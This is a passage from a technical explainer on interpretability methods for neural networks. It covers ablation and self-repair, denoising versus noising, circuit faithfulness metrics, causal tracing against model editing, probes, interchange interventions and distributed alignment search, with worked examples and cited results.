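The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because those layers affect the output mainly through later ones. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads help mainly by changing where the name movers attend. A direct effect near zero therefore doesn't show that a component is unused.

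Wang and colleagues' path patching of head 9.9 comes close to measuring a direct effect, but their result also includes whatever the MLPs do with the head's output.

### Why a small effect does not show that a component is idle

After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They picked the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. On ordinary runs, four of these heads resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of a clause. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

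McGrath and colleagues tested for self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each layer in turn, using replacement values from 15 other prompts, and measured how much every later layer directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. In their illustrative cases, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

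Those experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on a million tokens of varied text and found partial self-repair in the later layers of several model families. Some self-repair occurred even when the ablated head had no other head or MLP after it.

The explanation is the final rescaling, which divides the stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor *S′* is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes, the effect on a token's logit $\ell$ is

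$$\text{TE} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE} - \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell$$

In an invented example, the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The total effect is then 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, so more than half of the loss disappears even though no other component has compensated for the head. At a ratio of 1.04, the total effect is −0.08, so removing a helpful head raises the logit. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. They estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough indication. Rescaling affects logit differences less, because the correction is proportional to the score. For GPT-2 small's average difference of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 would restore only about 0.07.

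A later component that opposes the head can also make DE larger than TE. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, but no component has replaced the head's contribution. The head's net contribution was 0.3, and TE measures it correctly. With a true backup, the intact model relies on the head more than TE indicates.

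A researcher who measures only DE and TE for the head can't tell the two cases apart without also checking whether later components started helping or merely stopped opposing. Rushing and Nanda note that earlier research on the indirect object task partly attributed the backup behaviour to heads that suppress copied names and do so less after the ablation. Real replacement and reduced opposition may therefore both explain why the drop is only 5%.

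There is also some evidence that the backup heads can do the same job as the name movers. The backup heads began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One possible explanation is that the name movers leave a signal in the stream that the job is done. Ablating them would remove that signal, and a later head would then do the job.

### Ablating five induction heads in six models

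The effect of removing similar heads can vary greatly between models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026), who was not part of the group that studied the indirect object task, ablated induction heads, which help models continue repeated patterns. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict only the second block, by copying the first. Wang measured copying by the induction gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

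In each model, Wang chose the five heads whose attention best fitted the induction pattern and replaced their outputs with averages. He also ablated a larger "community" containing most or all of these heads. He had found the communities from the weights alone, by grouping heads whose weights would let them read each other's outputs. The table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation removed. Values above 100% mean that the model did worse on the second block than on the first.

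| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
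| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The five heads accounted for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. Wang attaches a caveat to the top figure, which comes from GPT-Neo, because that model's copying also collapsed when he ablated random sets of 32 heads. Without GPT-Neo, the range is 3.6% to 60.8%.

The low figures partly reflect the choice of measure. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five heads raised the loss on the second block from 0.20 to 0.62, which means the geometric mean probability the model assigned to the right token fell from 82% to 54%. This increase in loss is substantial, but it is only 4.7% of the gain because the first-block loss is above 12.

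Wang interprets the low figures as compensation by other heads. They could also arise without self-repair, if many heads were already copying and the model could lose five of them with little effect. This would fit Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. Deciding between the two explanations would require measuring whether the remaining heads changed their contributions after the ablation.

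### Why a large effect does not reveal a role

Ablating a component of a language model resembles the sudden silencing in the zebra finch experiment, which Hu and colleagues take from Otchy and colleagues (2015). The silencing disrupted the birds' singing at once, whereas birds with permanent lesions later recovered their song. Training fitted the later layers' weights to the component's usual output, and those weights stay fixed during the ablation. The nearest equivalent of the birds' recovery would be further training without the component. If the behaviour returned, this would show that a similar network can produce it without the component, but not what the component did in the original network.

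A component whose removal has a large effect might therefore compute the answer, pass it on, or provide a steady background level that later layers depend on. In GPT-2 small, ablating all the MLPs after the first makes the model score the wrong name higher on average, but this doesn't identify any operation that the MLPs perform.

### Joint ablations and matched controls

If a researcher suspects that component *B* covers for component *A*, the obvious test is to ablate both. But a large joint effect could come entirely from *B*. The informative quantity is how much the score falls when *A* goes too, once *B* is already missing:

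$$N(A \mid B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, m(x \mid do(B = \tilde{b})) - m(x \mid do(A = \tilde{a},\, B = \tilde{b})) \,\big]$$

In Wang's results for GPT-2 small, ablating head 4.11, which is also a previous token head in the indirect object circuit, destroyed only 1.9% of the induction gain. Ablating the 24 other community heads that were not among the five induction heads destroyed 13.5%, and ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. Removing head 4.11 therefore destroyed another 59.4 percentage points of the gain when the other 24 heads were already missing.

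Wang and colleagues used the same idea to check that every head belonged in their circuit. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution, often the rest of its class. With that set removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, and they ran the test with everything outside the circuit already ablated, so the result doesn't show that the full model needs each head.

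A joint test of head 9.9 would first ablate heads 9.6, 10.0 and the eight backup name movers, then ablate 9.9 as well. A large further drop in performance would show that head 9.9 can support the behaviour when those ten heads are missing. The direct effect is a better measure of the head's contribution in the intact model.

Joint ablation also requires choosing which possible backups to ablate, and the right choice may differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons that compensated most for one head. No neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. *Causal Interventions*, an undated page of research notes, accordingly says that a paired ablation can rule out compensation only by the named backups. It also calls the effect of a single ablation a lower bound on one kind of causal role. That holds only if the replacement activation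 does no damage itself, since spoofing can raise the measured effect above the true one. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the final rescaling factor fixed to limit such damage.

The more components a researcher removes, the more likely the model is to fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. Comparing the result with that of removing random sets helps to detect this, provided the random sets have the same number of components from each layer as the original. In GPT-2 small, removing the 30-head community destroyed 94.7% of the induction gain, whereas removing the most damaging of five matched random sets destroyed 4.9%. Removing the 24 heads alone destroyed 13.5%, but this is unremarkable because removing one of their matched random sets destroyed 36.1%.

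Matching control sets by layer is difficult when the target is large. The community in Pythia-2.8B includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and fills more than half of many layers, so Wang couldn't build layer-matched sets without reusing community heads. Removing those sets, which shared 222 heads with the community, destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Removing random sets drawn only from outside the community destroyed 2.9%, but those sets came from a different mix of layers. The result therefore can't rule out that removing so many heads from the community's layers would have stopped the copying regardless of which heads were chosen.

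## What restoring or isolating a component shows about sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a behaviour persists without a component. The converse test supplies the component's contribution and checks whether the behaviour appears. If it does, researchers call the component sufficient, but they base that claim on three different kinds of experiment. In the table, *x* is a clean prompt, *x′* is a corrupted one, and $z(x)$ is the value that component *z* takes on *x*.

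| Experiment | Score to measure | What stays running | What the result takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a clean activation in a corrupted run | $m(x' \mid do(z = z(x)))$ | The whole model | The clean computation that produced $z(x)$, and everything the two prompts share |
| Run a circuit *C* with all else ablated | $m(x \mid do(\bar{C} = \tilde{c}))$ | The circuit and any parts exempt from ablation | Those exempt parts, and the information that the replacement values preserve |
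| Push an activation along a vector *v* | $m(x \mid do(z = z(x) + \alpha v))$ | The whole model | That the new value resembles one the component takes in ordinary use |

Here $\bar{C}$ stands for everything outside the circuit, $\tilde{c}$ for the replacement values and α for the strength of the push.

A component is sufficient only in combination with the components left running. If every other head were ablated, head 9.9 would receive no signal about which name to avoid, so it would probably fail. But a researcher can raise the logit of any name by adding a suitable vector to the head's output, whether or not the head normally moves names.

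### Denoising and noising

Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, and "noising" for putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour, but neither result implies the other.

They give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but denoising the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing.

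The neuron appears sufficient on its own because its clean value already includes the result of the head's computation. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of activations that together carry the relevant information at some stage, but it doesn't show that earlier components are unnecessary. Similarly, head 9.9's clean output already reflects the S-inhibition heads' influence on where the head attends, so restoring that output can't separate the effect of moving the name from the effect of choosing which name to move.

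### Two components, two opposite verdicts

Suppose two networks each have components A and B, and both components output 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The first network's score is max(A, B), and the second's is min(A, B).

| Run | A | B | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
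| Corrupted, with A denoised | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the max network, noising A does not lower the score and denoising A restores the full score, so A is sufficient but not necessary. In the min network, noising A eliminates the score and denoising A restores none of it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. The same holds for B. A researcher who only noised single components would conclude that the max network uses neither, and one who only denoised them would conclude the same about the min network. Noising A leaves the two components in the same state as denoising B, so here a test of A's necessity is also a test of B's sufficiency.

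The max network acts like an OR gate and the min network like an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates but note that self-repair usually restores only part of the loss. If B reached only 3 on the clean prompt, noising A in the max network would lower the output from 4 to 3, and noising B would not change it.

Components can also add their contributions. If the score is (A + B)/2, noising A lowers the score by 2 points and denoising A restores them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats this as a third kind of gate, the adder, and proves what each direction of patching can recover. Both noising and denoising find every input to adder gates. Only noising finds every input to AND gates, and only denoising finds every input to OR gates, so a search for a circuit's components needs both.

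Head 9.9 seems to take part in all three arrangements. Its direct contribution adds to those of the other name movers, the backup heads can partly replace it, and it depends on the S-inhibition heads to steer its attention. So it is not surprising that He and colleagues could not transfer the answer with only one or two heads.

### Examples from a protein model and a model of tables

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, found an arrangement close to an AND gate in ESM2-8M, a six-layer model that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model usually predicts it when the first position is hidden. Two heads, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6, are central to this prediction. The layer 1 head alone restored the prediction in 50% of sequences, the layer 6 head alone in 5%, and both together in all of them. When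 the researchers added both heads' outputs without letting the layer 1 head influence the layer 6 head, the prediction returned in only 15% of sequences. The layer 6 head therefore needs the layer 1 head to help build its query.

Denoising can also fail when the component does what the claim describes. Jedryszek and Crook took the layer 6 head's activations from sequences where the model predicted methionine and inserted them into sequences made of one repeated amino acid. The model didn't switch to methionine in any of them. They attribute this to other parts of the model favouring the repeated amino acid strongly enough to outweigh the head's effect. A researcher who recorded only the top prediction could wrongly conclude that the head doesn't promote methionine.

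*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares ablation with restoration in TabPFN-2.5, a model that predicts missing values in tables. The paper studies the attention heads that move information between columns. Each of the model's 18 layers has three, numbered 0 to 2. In the first experiment, the model had to predict *ab* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* were random numbers in the table. The table below gives the largest effects in standard deviations.

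| Head number | Largest ablation effect | Largest restoration effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015, layer 13 | 0.228, layer 13 |
| 1 | 0.016, layer 12 | 0.196, layer 12 |
| 2 | 0.076, layer 0 | 0.228, layer 6 |

Gupta and colleagues describe head 2 as most necessary at layer 0 and most restorable at layer 6. Heads with the same number in different layers are separate components, so the result is better read as showing that ablation and restoration identify different components. One possible reason is that a head in layer 0 processes almost raw input, so restoring it leaves most of the corruption in place, whereas the clean value at layer 6 includes the results of six earlier layers.

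That explanation can't account for all their results. In a second experiment, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 columns. Ablating head 2 now had its largest effect at layer 16, and restoring it at layer 13 moved the prediction away from the clean value by 18.5% of the gap. Clean activations can evidently conflict with the corrupted computation around them. Gupta and colleagues caution that results from two synthetic datasets aren't enough to establish a general pattern.

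### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Restoring all of a circuit's activations at once doesn't show that the circuit can work alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that clean information can then also travel through connections outside the circuit. The stricter test is to run the clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit.

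Wang and colleagues used this test to define three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only circuit *C* is intact, let *M* be the full model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without the components in *K*.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Faithfulness:}\quad & |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small} \\
\text{Completeness:}\quad & |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C \\
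\text{Minimality:}\quad & \text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is a } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ such that} \\
& |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}
\end{aligned}
$$

The max network shows that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A circuit containing only A scores 4, the same as the full network, so it is perfectly faithful. Removing A from both reduces the circuit's score to 0, but the full network still scores 4 because it has B. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The circuit containing both A and B is complete. It is also minimal, because once B is removed, removing A lowers the score.

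The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the full model responded similarly. They then searched for the most damaging subsets by adding one component at a time, and found some for which the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model's response to losing these heads must therefore depend heavily on something outside the circuit. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. Every head met the minimality criterion at the low 1% threshold described earlier.

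Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can appear to recover all of a model's performance if it omits some of the components that support the answer and all of those that oppose it.

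The 87% figure shows that the 26 heads are largely sufficient for identifying indirect objects with the support of the MLPs, the embeddings, the rescaling steps and the ablated heads' average outputs, but not that they can do it unaided.

A circuit's apparent sufficiency can depend on components that the test left intact, as it did in Jedryszek and Crook's protein model. The smallest working circuit consisted mainly of the two attention heads when they ablated components only at the hidden position, but it also needed MLPs in the early layers when they ablated components at every position. In the first test, the full model still processed the start-of-sequence token, which the layer 6 head reads.

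The isolated circuit also behaved differently from the full model on other inputs. It predicted methionine at the first position more strongly than the full model did, but it also predicted methionine at 41% of internal positions, where the full model never did. A faithfulness test restricted to the first position would have missed the predictions at internal positions.

### How the ablation changes a faithfulness score

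Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the indirect object circuit while varying one part of the test at a time. They measured faithfulness by expressing the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components rather than whole components | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt rather than with averages | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
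| Ablate at every token position rather than keep the circuit's own positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the subject before the indirect object | Higher than with the opposite order |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as connections at particular token positions, so ablating the other connections at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. This test gave a median score well above 100%, compared with their original 87%.

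A circuit's score can depend on whether the averaging is done before or after taking the ratio. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the ratios for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model's difference is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large. A circuit that scores 2 where the model scores 0.01 gets 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without the outliers, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.

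They traced part of this sensitivity to the fact that the correct circuit itself can depend on the ablation method. They studied tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from known algorithms. One calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only positional information. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the correct circuit has to include the connection. Swapping in an activation from another prompt leaves the information intact, since positions don't change between prompts, so the correct circuit can omit the connection. Three circuit-finding algorithms recovered the circuit without the connection perfectly, but none fully recovered the one that zero ablation requires.

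The choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit is tested on. For the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should only choose between names. Readers can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing which ablation was used.

Circuits made of learned features can also score far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 7% for one circuit and 348% for another, both for sentences that are ambiguous until a later word resolves them. Lowering the threshold for including features brought the scores closer to 100%, though not steadily.

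### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used restoration to study where language models store facts. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Store its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again.
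3. Repeat the noisy run with a clean activation restored at one token and layer, and record how much of the probability returns.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for this prompt in which the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, ten in this example, so the method doesn't isolate a single layer. It is also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that with slightly weaker noise, the model can recover the right answer without any restoration.

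Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects for MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. So they chose an MLP in this range for ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

If tracing shows where to edit a model, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they edited the model at one of several layers to produce a false answer, and measured how far the edit raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. They then compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was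 close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

This result may be partly due to ROME working well at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and editing was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

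Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing. It helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a forward pass, while editing shows where a change can override that information. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates at others. They also admit a difficulty with this explanation. Later layers depend on particular inputs from earlier ones, so the location of an edit ought to matter more.

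### Pushing an activation until the behaviour changes

If an edit can succeed far from where tracing locates a fact, a successful edit is weak evidence of location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests this with attention heads that a previous method had associated with truthfulness. These heads appeared to have a clear advantage over 16 randomly chosen heads when their activations were shifted in the simple way that method used. An optimised shift worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning the whole model, but it often worked just as well at the random heads, so the apparent advantage had depended on how well the shift was optimised.

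Every attention head writes to the same residual stream, so an optimiser with enough freedom to choose the vector added to one head's output can often produce an effect that normally comes from other components. Adding a vector is more informative about a component if the vector comes from that component's own activity and the effect changes with the input as the claim predicts.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) prompted the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model with false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, from which it learned to add 1 to every answer. When they replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt with correct sums, accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model returned to ordinary addition. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

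They then tested sufficiency by adding head outputs to a prompt that contained no sums, such as "2=2, 3=?", where the model would normally answer 3. Adding the outputs of nine heads, including the original six, raised the logit of the next higher number across the digits they tested. One head promoted that number, another suppressed the original number, and a third promoted all larger digits. This is good evidence that the nine heads jointly supply the extra 1, but not that any one of them is sufficient.

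It is also hard to interpret a failed attempt to induce a behaviour by adding a vector to a model's activations. Gupta and colleagues tried to make TabPFN treat tables as if their values depended on the product *ab*. They averaged the difference between activations on tables with and without the product, then added the result to the residual stream at layer 0, where ablating head 2 had the largest effect. This produced no improvement on new data at any strength they tried. The individual differences were large, but they varied so much between samples that averaging shrank them about 300-fold. The experiment therefore shows that this average vector couldn't produce the behaviour, but a vector tailored to each sample might.

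## What information a component carries and whether the model uses it

Researchers often describe a component by the information it carries, as in "head 9.9 carries the indirect object's name". Changing the model's answer by adding a vector to the head's output doesn't support that description. The description is also ambiguous. It can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own experiment: that an observer could read the name from the head's output, that later parts of the model use the name, or that the same output would have the same effect in another prompt.

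### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a component's activations. If a probe can predict from head 9.9's output whether the indirect object is Mary or Alice, on prompts outside its training set, the output carries information about the name. The probe's success doesn't show that any other part of the model uses that information.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Two of its activations, *u* and *v*, equal *a* + *b*, and the network outputs *u* + *c*. A probe can read *a* + *b* perfectly from either activation, but changing *v* never changes the output.

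Philip Quirke, in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Elazar and colleagues (2021) to make the point that linear probes can recover information a model doesn't use. In his own study, he selected attention heads in three language models because ablating them damaged one type of task, such as arithmetic or questions about dates. Probes identified the type of task from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. But heads drawn at random from the same layers separated the task types at least as well, so being able to decode the task type from a head's output didn't help identify the heads that mattered.

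A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the activation may hold the property in a form too complicated for that classifier.

### Interchange interventions on a small sum

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change the information and predict the result. An interchange intervention does this by giving one variable the value it takes on another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, that component *z* carries *S*, and that the network then adds *c*. The test has four steps:

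1. Write the hypothesis as a small program: *S* = *a* + *b*, then output *S* + *c*.
2. Choose a base prompt, 2 + 3 + 4, and a source prompt, 6 + 5 + 1. *S* is 5 on the base and 11 on the source.
3. Run the program on the base with *S* forced to 11. It outputs 11 + 4 = 15, which is the predicted counterfactual output.
4. Patch the activation of *z* from the source run into a run on the base, and compare the network's answer with 15.

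The numbers matter. The base prompt's own answer is 9 and the source prompt's is 12, so the network can't produce 15 by ignoring the swap or by repeating the source's answer. With these two prompts, other hypotheses about *z* also predict different outputs:

| What *z* carries | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| *a* | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| *b* | 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 |
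| *c* | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| *a* + *b* | 11 + 4 = 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The final answer | 12 |

One pair of prompts could match by luck, so researchers repeat the test on a set *D* of base and source pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the program agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N(b \mid do(z = z(s))) = P(b \mid do(S = S(s))) \,\big]$$

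Here *N* is the network's answer, *P* is the program's, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The score depends on how the researcher chooses the pairs. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, *S* is the same on both prompts in 6.7% of pairs, and on those pairs a swap that has no effect still counts as a match. If the variable has only two values, such a swap could match about half the time.

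High accuracy shows that the network uses the activation of *z* as it would use a value of *a* + *b*, but the addition may not have happened yet. If *z* held *a* and *b* separately, replacing both would also give 15. In that case, replacing some smaller part of *z* should change *a* alone and give 13, so a researcher can search for such a part.

Low accuracy has several possible causes. The network may add *b* and *c* first, or *S* may be somewhere else. Another component may hold a second copy of *S*, so the swap changes only one of the two copies the network uses. The swap may also create a combination of activations that never occurs in ordinary runs.

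### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide the theory behind this test. They treat the program and the network as two causal models of the same process, one coarse and one detailed. An alignment assigns each variable of the program its own group of activations in the network, leaves the remaining activations unassigned, and translates each group's activations into values of the program's variable. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that the alignment covers,

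$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

$L_i$ is the state of the network under the intervention, and τ translates that state into the program's terms. $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the program under the matching intervention. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give exactly the same result as translating the intervention and running the program under it, so the condition either holds or fails. IIA is a graded version that compares only the outputs and averages over a chosen set of interventions.

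Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task about four shapes. The right answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A simple program compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. The researchers designed a small network to follow this program, with four neurons holding the first comparison and four others holding the second. When only the first pair matches, the network outputs "false". If a researcher replaces the values of the second group of neurons with their values from an input whose second pair matches, the output changes to "true", as the program predicts.

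Researchers can rule out some alignments without running a swap. If *z* takes the same value for 2 + 3 as for 2 + 4, no translation can turn that value into both 5 and 6, so *z* can't carry *S*.

A trained network doesn't come with an alignment to a program, so the early method required choosing which alignments to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a limitation, because researchers could miss a structure that was present. A failed test therefore counts against the program only under the alignment tested, since the same program may pass under another.

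### Searching for a direction that carries the variable

A variable also needn't occupy whole neurons or heads. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a set of directions that carry it together. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a component's activation vectors on the base and source prompts, and let the rows of the matrix *Q* be perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = h_b + Q^\top Q\,(h_s - h_b)$$

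which takes the source's values along the chosen directions and keeps the base's values along all others. It then looks for

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; \text{IIA}(Q)$$

The search starts from random directions and adjusts them on training pairs. A count of matches has no useful gradient, so implementations usually increase the probability of the predicted answer instead.

Suppose that *z* consists of two neurons and that the later network computes *S* as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. On the base prompt the neurons are at (3, 4), so *S* is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. On the source they are at (5, 10), so *S* is 3 + 8 = 11. Swapping only the first neuron gives 6.2, and swapping only the second gives 9.8. Swapping along the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves the base activation to (6.6, 8.8), which gives exactly 11. The activation's value in the perpendicular direction stays the same as on the base prompt.

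If the directions also work on new pairs, the network responds to that subspace as the program responds to *S*. This is weaker evidence than the same score for a component that the researcher chose in advance, because the search was trained to match the program's predictions. With a flexible enough search, almost any program may fit. If DAS fails, the search found no linear subspace of the chosen size, at that layer and token, that behaves like *S*. The network may still represent *S* non-linearly or across several tokens, or the training may not have found a good solution.

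### Which methods find causal variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares DAS with other ways of locating a variable. The simplest alternative swaps the whole activation vector. The other three learn a mask, which is a list of the entries to swap. The entries are the vector's raw dimensions in one method, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) in another, and the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders in the third. The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

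| Method | Position of the right choice | Symbol of the right choice | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on raw dimensions | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

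The first two variables come from the hypothesis that the model answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the right choice and then looking up the symbol there. Suppose the base prompt labels its choices A to D and the fourth is right, while the source prompt labels them P to S and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, and swapping in the source's symbol should make it answer Q. These answers differ, so the test can distinguish the two variables, and DAS found both.

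DAS had the highest average in every column of the table. Mueller and colleagues point out that this isn't surprising, because only DAS learned its directions from the hypothesis. The comparison between the masks is more informative, since autoencoder features generally did no better than raw dimensions. Features that look meaningful to a person may therefore be no better than ordinary vector entries for locating a known variable.

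The whole-vector row shows why a perfect score can be uninformative. Once the model has computed its answer, replacing the entire vector at the last token also replaces the answer. This explains the 100% score at the best layer, but the score doesn't show where in the vector the symbol is.

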